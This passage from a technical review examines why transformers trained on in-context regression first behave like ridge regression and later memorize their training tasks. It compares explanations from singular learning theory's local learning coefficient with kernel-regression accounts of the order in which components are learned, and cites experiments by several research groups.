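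If the two exponents are equal, as in $x^2y^2$, the process stops at the origin, where the axes cross. The origin has the same LLC as the rest of the axes but a higher multiplicity. A two-parameter network that multiplies its input by $ab$ has this loss when the correct slope is zero, so noise alone would draw both $a$ and $b$ to zero.

These steps are heuristic, but Larsson proves a general result for any real-analytic loss. The zero-loss set divides into parts according to LLC and multiplicity. For each part, the mathematical form describing the random motion converges, after rescaling, to a limit that defines a continuous random process on that part. This process can leave its part only by reaching a more singular one or leaving the region under study. The result also covers weight decay.

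Several steps between this theorem and real training remain open:

- Larsson does not prove that the original process converges to the limiting one, or that the motions on different parts join into a single process.
- Real gradient noise varies with direction and position, and the proof does not extend directly to it.
- The theorem covers exact minima, including connected sets of local minima. Whether a similar drift occurs among parameters that are only nearly optimal is unknown.
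- The loss is the one measured on a fixed dataset, while singular learning theory usually concerns the expected loss as the dataset grows.

In this theory, with a small learning rate η, reducing the loss takes on the order of 1/η steps, while drifting along the zero-loss set takes on the order of 1/η². For η = 0.001, these are a thousand and a million steps, though the actual numbers also depend on the size of the noise and the shape of the loss. Such a slow drift might help explain why the LLC of regression transformers falls late in training, when their loss hardly changes.

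The drift does not explain why the transformers leave the ridge solution, because ridge and the memorizing predictor have different training losses and so do not belong to the same zero-loss set. The drift is also towards lower LLC, whereas leaving ridge should raise the LLC.

A rough extension of the example shows how a difference in loss would oppose the drift. Suppose the loss also falls along the x-axis away from the crossing, with a small constant slope c. The average push on x becomes $\beta c - 2/x$, which is zero at $x = 2/(\beta c)$, or 0.2 for β = 1,000 and c = 0.01. The pull towards the more singular region is stronger than the effect of the slope only when x is below this balance point. Dividing the learning rate by ten moves the balance point to 0.02, so the slope has the stronger effect almost everywhere. This is at least consistent with Wurgaft and colleagues' finding that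 some networks memorized more completely when the learning rate fell during training.

### Grokking as a choice between basins

Cullen and colleagues' account of grokking also concerns solutions with similar training loss. Their networks have K hidden neurons that square their inputs, and they learn modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a prime p. Cullen and colleagues derive LLC formulas for an early, memorizing solution and a later, generalizing one.

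In the memorizing solution, the first layer keeps its random starting weights and only the output layer fits the data. The LLC then lies between $p(2p-1)/2$ and $pK/2$. For a typical generalizing solution that uses all its neurons, the LLC is $K(3p-1)/2$.

The account requires the generalizing solution to have a lower LLC than the memorizing one, but these formulas do not show that it does. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, as in Cullen and colleagues' main experiment, the memorizing LLC is between about 2,800 and 27,100, and the generalizing LLC is about 80,900. They note that a trained network may effectively use fewer distinct neurons, which would lower its LLC. The generalizing network would have to use at most 343 distinct neurons for its LLC to fall below the upper memorizing value, and at most 35 to fall below the lower one. The two formulas also describe different models, because the memorizing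 formula assumes a fixed first layer and counts only the output weights.

In their experiments, the estimated LLC at the end of training grew linearly with both p and K, as the formula for generalizing solutions predicts. The estimates depend heavily on the sampler's settings, so this result supports the predicted scaling but not the predicted values.

The better evidence for the ranking comes from measurements during training. Across 100 random seeds, the LLC rose to a peak after the networks had memorized the training data, then fell while accuracy on new examples improved sharply. Cullen and colleagues estimated the LLC from training data alone, so accuracy on new examples did not directly enter the estimates. A measure of curvature followed the LLC through this transition, but later rose while the LLC continued to fall.

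The fall is consistent with how a posterior would weight solutions of equal loss, and with the direction of Larsson's drift. It does not show that either causes grokking. The networks also had weight decay, which can simplify a solution by itself.

### Changing the LLC on purpose

Measurements during training can show only that the LLC changes along with the solution. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tried to change which algorithm a network learns by changing the candidates' LLCs.

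In one experiment, small transformers were trained to decide whether a sequence of parentheses is correctly nested. The training data left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but are not correctly nested. A network could therefore classify every training example correctly either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. The omitted sequences distinguish the two rules, because a network rejects them if it checks nesting and accepts them if it only compares counts.

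Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so the posterior should favour the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet estimated how giving more weight to each training example would change the LLC of networks that had learned one rule or the other. They picked examples that affected the two LLCs differently, generated more like them, and added these to make two new training sets. Both rules still classified all the added sequences correctly.

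The first set contained extra "almost nested" sequences, which would be valid except for two additional closing parentheses at the end. Wang and Murfet expected these to raise the LLC of the nesting rule. Measurements on 15 existing networks confirmed this, with almost no change for the counting rule. They then trained 100 new networks on each dataset:

| Training data | Effect on LLC | Mean accuracy on omitted sequences |
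|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" sequences | Rises for the nesting rule | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" sequences | Falls for both rules, most for the nesting rule | 0.497 |

With the "almost nested" set, all 100 networks learned to count. Wang and Murfet designed the "almost equal" set, which contained extra sequences whose counts nearly matched, to raise the LLC of the counting rule. It instead lowered the LLCs of both rules, but this still gave the nesting rule a relative advantage, and more networks learned it. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data may have been too large for their method, which assumes small changes.

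In both cases, the networks moved towards the rule whose relative LLC had fallen. This is stronger evidence than a correlation during training, because Wang and Murfet chose the data before they trained the new networks. But the added sequences also changed the gradients at every step, so they may have made one rule faster to learn, and the change in LLC may have been a side effect. Wang and Murfet present it as a hypothesis that SGD finds the solutions a posterior favours, which their results support but do not prove.

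The same method would be harder to apply to transient ridge because changing the training tasks usually also changes the loss gap. Turnbull and Simon's sets of 256 tasks, which networks memorized at different times, are a possible starting point. Researchers could calculate the loss gap for each set and estimate the LLC of networks that have memorized it. If, among sets with nearly the same loss gap, networks took longer to memorize those that led to higher LLCs, that would be evidence that complexity itself delays the departure from ridge.

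## Solvable models in which ridge-like behaviour is unfinished learning

In the explanation based on a tradeoff between loss and complexity, ridge and the memorizing predictor are two solutions, and training moves from one to the other. Turnbull and Simon derive transient ridge with a single target, the memorizing predictor. In their theory, the model learns this predictor in parts, and the parts it learns first add up to something close to ridge.

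### Kernel regression and the order of learning

Their theory concerns kernel regression, which makes predictions from similarities between inputs. Here each input z is a whole context, with L labelled examples and one new input to label. A fixed formula, the kernel, gives the similarity k(z, z′) of any two contexts. After n training contexts, the prediction is

$$f(z) = a_1\,k(z, z_1) + \dots + a_n\,k(z, z_n),$$

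and training chooses only the weights $a_1, \dots, a_n$. This is equivalent to linear regression on a fixed, possibly infinite, list of features of the context. A transformer, by contrast, changes its features as it trains, which is known as feature learning.

For a given distribution of contexts, every kernel has a set of component functions (eigenfunctions), each with a strength called its eigenvalue. The target is a weighted sum of these components. An established approximate theory gives the average fraction of each component that kernel regression recovers:

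$$\text{fraction learned} = \frac{\mu}{\mu + \zeta}.$$

Here μ is the component's eigenvalue, and ζ is a threshold that falls as n grows, so that the fractions add up to about n. Components with large eigenvalues are therefore learned first. The size of a component in the target does not affect the fraction learned.

Turnbull and Simon worked out the components for contexts generated from M training tasks, using kernels that depend only on the lengths of the two contexts and the angle between them. The components are approximately polynomials in the numbers in the context, and those of lower degree have larger eigenvalues. Turnbull and Simon have not proved this in general, but it closely matches the components they computed numerically for four kernels.

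### Ridge as a simplified memorizing predictor

The memorizing predictor outputs exactly the average label for each context under the training distribution, so it is the target of the regression.

The earlier example with two tasks, +1 and −1, illustrates the memorizing solution's low-degree part. Let S be the sum of each input times its label. With noise variance 0.25, the memorizing estimate of the task is tanh(S/0.25), a steep curve that levels off at +1 and −1. Over training contexts with ten examples, the straight line that best fits this curve is S/12.25. Multiplying this line by the new input gives a polynomial of degree three, because each term is a product of one input, its label and the new input.

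Suppose the ten squared inputs add up to 10 and the labels happen to contain no noise:

| Estimate | Formula | True task +1 | True task 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizing | tanh(S/0.25) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best straight line | S/12.25 | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Ridge | S/10.25 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

The line comes only from the tasks +1 and −1, yet it gives a reasonable estimate for a task of 0.5. A learner that has found the line but not the bends in the curve will therefore give reasonable estimates for new tasks.

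The bends depend on finer statistics of the training tasks. Each product of an input and its label equals the task on average. To find the part of degree three, the regression in effect correlates one such product with the correct answer, which also depends on the task, so the result depends on the tasks' covariance. Degree five involves three copies of the task and degree seven involves four. After subtracting what the lower degrees already explain, these parts depend on the third cumulant, which measures skewness, and the fourth, which measures how heavy the tails are compared with a Gaussian's. A Gaussian's cumulants above the second are zero. Tasks that are +1 or −1 with equal probability have the same mean and variance as a standard Gaussian, but their fourth cumulant is −2.

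Turnbull and Simon also prove an exact version of the relationship. Replacing the M training tasks with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance removes the higher cumulants and turns the memorizing predictor into ridge regression with that mean and covariance.

The match with degree three is much weaker. In eight dimensions with 15 examples and noise variance 0.25, the best degree-three predictor has an expected squared error of about 3.1 on new tasks, excluding label noise, compared with about 0.3 for ridge and 8 for always predicting zero. The degree-three part approaches ridge only when the context is much longer than the number of dimensions. Panwar and colleagues' transformer with 256 tasks matched ridge at every context length, so it had learned considerably more than this part. Turnbull and Simon conjecture that networks that learn features pick up the next ridge-like term,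 of degree five, earlier than a kernel would.

### Three phases of learning

| Phase | Part learned | Task statistics involved | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Degree one | Mean | Applies the average training task, whatever the context |
| 2 | Degree three | Covariance | Estimates the task from the examples, roughly as ridge does |
| 3 | Degree five and above | Third and higher cumulants | Pulls the estimate towards the nearest training tasks |

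The error on training tasks falls throughout, while the error on new tasks falls until the end of phase 2 and then rises. The kernel needs about L²D²/2 samples to reach phase 2, or 8,192 for 16 examples in eight dimensions, because it first has to fit that many degree-two components that contribute nothing to the target. In a test with 16 tasks in five dimensions, the predicted curve agreed with kernel regression up to 50,000 samples, which was the most that Turnbull and Simon could run and far too few to reach the third phase.

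To reach it, they switched to a two-layer random-feature network, in which the first layer is random and frozen and SGD trains only the output weights. With eight tasks in four dimensions and five examples per context, the network learned the degree-three part between about 100,000 and a million samples, and its error on new tasks fell below that of the memorizing predictor. From about 10 million samples it learned the degree-five part, and the error rose again.

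This transience occurs in a model that cannot learn features. However, Turnbull and Simon chose random features that omit many components the target doesn't contain, such as those not linear in the new input. They expect ordinary kernels to behave the same way with more data, but the runs don't test that.

### How few tasks are enough

The theory also explains why transience disappears when M is very small. If M is no larger than the number of dimensions D, the tasks do not cover every direction, and the degree-three part can only predict the mean task in the uncovered directions. In Carroll and colleagues' eight-dimensional experiment, transience emerged between six and 16 tasks. Their estimated LLC for memorizing overtakes that of ridge at this boundary, but the training tasks also begin to cover the space at roughly the same point.

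In an extreme test of the idea, Turnbull and Simon trained a random-feature network on only four tasks in three dimensions. The tasks had zero mean and identity covariance, which places them at the corners of a regular tetrahedron. With 96 examples per context, the network generalized almost perfectly from about the millionth training sample until training ended at nearly a billion. This was a single run, and with unlimited data the network would eventually memorize.

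These four tasks are the corners of a tetrahedron, so their distribution is strongly skewed and far from Gaussian. The network generalizes because the tasks have the right mean and covariance. How long it kept generalizing must depend more on how slowly fixed features learn the higher-degree parts, which are also small when the context is long.

A similar experiment could separate the two explanations of the lower boundary in transformers. Nine tasks in eight dimensions can be chosen to be equally far apart, like the tetrahedron's corners, or drawn at random. Both sets contain the same number of task weights, so the solutions that memorize them should have similar LLCs. If transformers trained on the equally spaced tasks came much closer to ridge before moving away, task geometry would explain the boundary better than complexity does.

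Turnbull and Simon also varied M from 1 to 1,024 in random-feature networks. Performance on new tasks matched the memorizing predictor up to M = 4, then approached ridge as M rose to about 64. They stopped these runs once the networks had nearly learned the degree-three part, so the results show how M affects phase 2 but not whether a network would later leave it.

### Transformers trained on altered task sets

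If transformers also memorize through the higher cumulants, changing those cumulants should change when they memorize, even with M fixed. Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers with the Adam optimizer on three kinds of task set. Each set had 256 tasks in eight dimensions, with mean exactly zero and identity covariance.

| Task set | Odd cumulants | Size of fourth cumulant | Course of training |
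|---|---|---|---|
| Random Gaussian draws | Left as drawn | 5.2 to 5.7 | Approaches ridge, then memorizes |
| Symmetric, fourth cumulant reduced | Zero | 2.4 | Stays near ridge for longer |
| Symmetric, fourth cumulant removed | Zero | At most 0.002 | Still generalizes when training ends |

A symmetric set contains the negative of each of its tasks, so its odd cumulants are zero. The random set therefore differs from the two symmetric sets in its odd cumulants as well as its fourth. Comparing only the symmetric sets avoids this difference, and the networks still memorized later when the fourth cumulant was smaller.

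This is the best evidence that the theory applies to transformers, because it comes from an intervention that the theory suggested. The runs were fairly short, though. They lasted 300,000 steps of 64 sequences, or about 19 million sequences, while Carroll and colleagues' runs used eight times as many. Turnbull and Simon expect networks to memorize the third set eventually, through cumulants above the fourth.

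Storage requirements would, if anything, predict the opposite order, because a symmetric set has only 128 independent vectors, so a network could store it with half as many numbers as the random set. The loss gap probably differs little between the sets, because the memorizing predictor can identify one of 256 tasks after a few examples in either set. In Turnbull and Simon's theory, reducing the fourth cumulant moves more of this gap into parts of higher degree, which take longer to learn.

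### Transience without competing minima

The explanation by Carroll and colleagues needs one local minimum of the loss for ridge, another for the memorizing predictor and a difference in LLC between them. A random-feature network has none of these. Its output is linear in the trained weights w, so its expected squared error is

$$\ell(w) = \ell_{\min} + (w-w^*)^\top H\,(w-w^*),$$

where the matrix H does not depend on w. The loss is a single bowl, possibly with flat directions, and has no second minimum and no saddle. Every minimum has the same LLC, half the rank of H. The weights that give ridge-like predictions are just a point on the slope.

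The learner can still stay near that point for a long time. Under gradient descent, the fraction of a component with eigenvalue μ learned by time t is 1 − exp(−μt). If one component has eigenvalue 1 and helps on new tasks, and another has eigenvalue 0.001 and hurts, then at t = 10 the network has learned over 99.99% of the first and 1% of the second. At t = 1,000, it has learned 63% of the second. During the plateau in between, the network seems to be staying at a solution, although the gradient never reaches zero.

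All of this is consistent with Bayesian learning. Kernel regression with a penalty on large weights gives exactly the posterior mean of a Bayesian model with a Gaussian prior over functions and a noise variance equal to the penalty. As n grows, this posterior mean gives ridge-like predictions before it approaches the memorizing predictor. The posterior has a single peak throughout, which moves gradually.

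The preference for simple functions comes from the prior, which allows large coefficients for low-degree components and only small ones for high-degree components. In the free energy formula, the prior affects only the lower-order terms that Carroll and colleagues assumed would cancel. The formula also describes the limit of large n. A component with a small eigenvalue reaches that limit only once the data largely determine its coefficient, and by then the learner has memorized that part of the target. So this model has a tradeoff between loss and complexity, but the LLC does not measure that complexity.

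The argument shows that transience does not require two minima. It does not show that transformers lack them.

### What the LLC account can reply

Unlike kernel models, transformers are not linear in their parameters, so their solutions can have different LLCs. Carroll and colleagues measured a difference in LLC that changes sign at about the M where the boundary lies. The kernel theory gives another reason for the boundary to lie there, but it does not predict those LLCs.

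A second reply is that an LLC estimate has limited resolution. For the quadratic loss above, the standard estimator gives

$$\hat\lambda = \frac12\left(\frac{n\beta h_1}{n\beta h_1+\gamma} + \frac{n\beta h_2}{n\beta h_2+\gamma} + \dots\right),$$

where $h_1, h_2, \dots$ measure the curvature in each direction, nβ is the effective sample size and γ is the localization strength. Each term has the same form as the fraction learned in kernel regression. Directions with little curvature contribute almost nothing until the effective sample size is large. At low resolution, then, the high-degree components barely register, and the ridge-like predictor behaves like a minimum with a lower LLC. Chen and Murfet's idea of a coarser version of the data leads in the same direction. This would keep the tradeoff but give up the picture of two separate valleys.

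The linear model also shows how much the sampler's drift towards lower loss can distort LLC estimates during training. If the sampler has time to settle around the minimum, the estimate is too low by the effective sample size, nβ, times the remaining excess loss. With Carroll and colleagues' effective sample size of 30 and an excess loss of 1, the estimate is too low by 30. The estimate would then rise as the network left its ridge-like stage, even though the model has only one LLC. Their comparison at the end of training is less prone to this error. Applying the estimator to a random-feature network, where the true LLC is known, would show how large the effect is with short sampling chains.

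Comparing the LLCs of networks that have memorized each of the altered task sets would be a more direct test. Getting such a network for the third set would require a much longer run or training directly on the memorizing predictor's outputs. Suppose the loss gaps are nearly equal, and the LLCs are either equal or lower for the symmetric sets because those sets take less storage. The free energy formula's main terms would then predict no delay, and the order in which the network learns the parts would be the better explanation for the delay.

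Estimates from networks still near the ridge solution would also help. At a high enough effective sample size, the sampler should move towards lower loss. If the effective sample size needed for this rises as the fourth cumulant shrinks, the two accounts may describe the same thing at different levels of detail.

### A Bayesian learner with urns

*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) derives transience in the balls-and-urns task, where Wurgaft and colleagues had fitted their formula. The task has M urns and V types of ball, and each of N training sequences contains T draws from one urn. The generalizing predictor again adds one to the count of each type.

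They analyse an ideal Bayesian learner that knows M and V but not the contents of the urns. The contents amount to M(V−1) free numbers. By a standard result for regular models, the information that the training data provide about them grows as

$$\frac{M(V-1)}{2}\log N.$$

This is the complexity term of the free energy formula, with the LLC equal to half the number of parameters. The learner's average excess loss over the memorizing predictor is then about M(V−1)/(2NT), so the learner memorizes only when the total number of draws, NT, is much larger than the number of parameters describing the urns, which is roughly MV.

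This ideal learner makes the generalizing prediction even before it has any training data, because adding one to each count is the right response to an urn it knows nothing about. It generalizes only because it has not yet identified the training urns. A transformer must also learn how to count. Cagnetta and Christensen treat that as fitting V² parameters, which takes about V²/(2TG) sequences, where G is the improvement in loss over guessing uniformly. This number does not depend on M, so with enough urns the generalizing stage comes first. They do not prove that this second estimate applies to trained transformers.

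Their experiments fit both estimates. For one-layer transformers with various M and V, the loss curves nearly coincide when plotted against NT/(MV), with no fitted parameters. The loss on new urns also starts to rise at the same value of NT/(MV). With 512 urns, 32 types of ball and 128 draws per sequence, NT equals MV at only 128 sequences.

Each point on these curves is a separate network trained on a dataset of size N and evaluated at its best step, so N is the sample size, not the training time. That may explain why the Bayesian count works here, while the free energy formula predicts the switch in the regression runs thousands of times too early. The networks can learn what they need from a small dataset by training on it repeatedly. In a single pass through fresh data, much of the delay may be optimization time. Similarly, the amount of data needed to memorize is proportional to M here,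 whereas the training times that Wurgaft and colleagues measured in the same task grew faster than M.

### When a linear model shows no transience

*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* solves the training of a simplified transformer with linear attention. The transformer's prediction is linear in D(D+1) parameters, so an exact formula gives the weights at every moment of training. The posterior is a single Gaussian, and its free energy can be computed exactly and correctly predicts the losses after long training with noise.

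Each training context in this model has its own task, and training reuses the same contexts. In ten dimensions, training on 10 contexts raises the loss on new tasks without first lowering it, while training on 100 lowers it steadily.

Unlike the random-feature network, linear attention cannot represent the memorizing predictor, so with few contexts it fits those particular contexts instead of learning to recognize tasks. Its behaviour can therefore differ between few and many tasks without any transience. A linear model can show transience only if its features include the higher-degree parts, with smaller eigenvalues than the ridge-like part.

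### Evidence for separate mechanisms

In transformers trained on Markov chains, the generalizing and memorizing stages use different internal mechanisms. Gibson and colleagues traced these mechanisms by replacing the signals between parts of the network with their averages and measuring how the predictions changed. In the generalizing stage, the network finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages what followed them. In the memorizing stage, it combines evidence from the whole sequence into a vector that identifies the chain, and later layers use this vector to make predictions. When Gibson and colleagues copied the vector from one chain's sequence into another's, the network predicted with the first chain's probabilities.

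This is hard to reconcile with memorization being just a more finished version of the same computation. So is their result at 94 chains, near the lower boundary, where some of 64 networks that differed only in their random seed soon began to generalize and others had not done so after 50,000 steps. Kernel learning curves change gradually with M, and nothing in them would explain why otherwise identical experiments split into two groups.

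Gibson and colleagues explain the split as a race between the two mechanisms. The network's output mixes them, and whichever predicts better gets more weight. The other then receives smaller gradients and develops more slowly, so an early lead can decide the outcome. When they sped up memorization by telling the network which chain it was seeing, the number of chains needed for generalization rose tenfold.

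But one mechanism can sometimes both memorize and generalize, as in the kernel theory. A reduced model with only the memorizing mechanism also generalized when there were enough chains and the vector was large enough to hold all the transition probabilities. Applying the same tracing to regression transformers before and after they leave ridge would show whether they use one mechanism or separate ones.

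Carroll and colleagues summarize two other explanations based on learning speed or accuracy. Both come from classification tasks, where a network can either copy a label from the context or recall one stored in its weights. In Nguyen and Reddy's *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization during in-context learning* (2024), the network learns to use the context faster than it memorizes, and later stops doing so if a penalty targets the mechanism responsible. Carroll and colleagues' networks moved away from the ridge solution without weight decay, so regression doesn't seem to need such a penalty. *Toward understanding in-context vs. in-weight learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives an explanation based on accuracy. For a rare class, predictions from the context are at first more accurate than those from the few examples seen in training,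 but stored labels become more accurate as examples accumulate. This explanation applies more easily to regression, since each task makes up only 1/M of the training data and a larger M makes every task rarer. Singh and colleagues' later paper, *Strategy coopetition explains the emergence and transience of in-context learning* (2025), describes two strategies that compete but also share parts of the network, so the first would also be a step towards the second.
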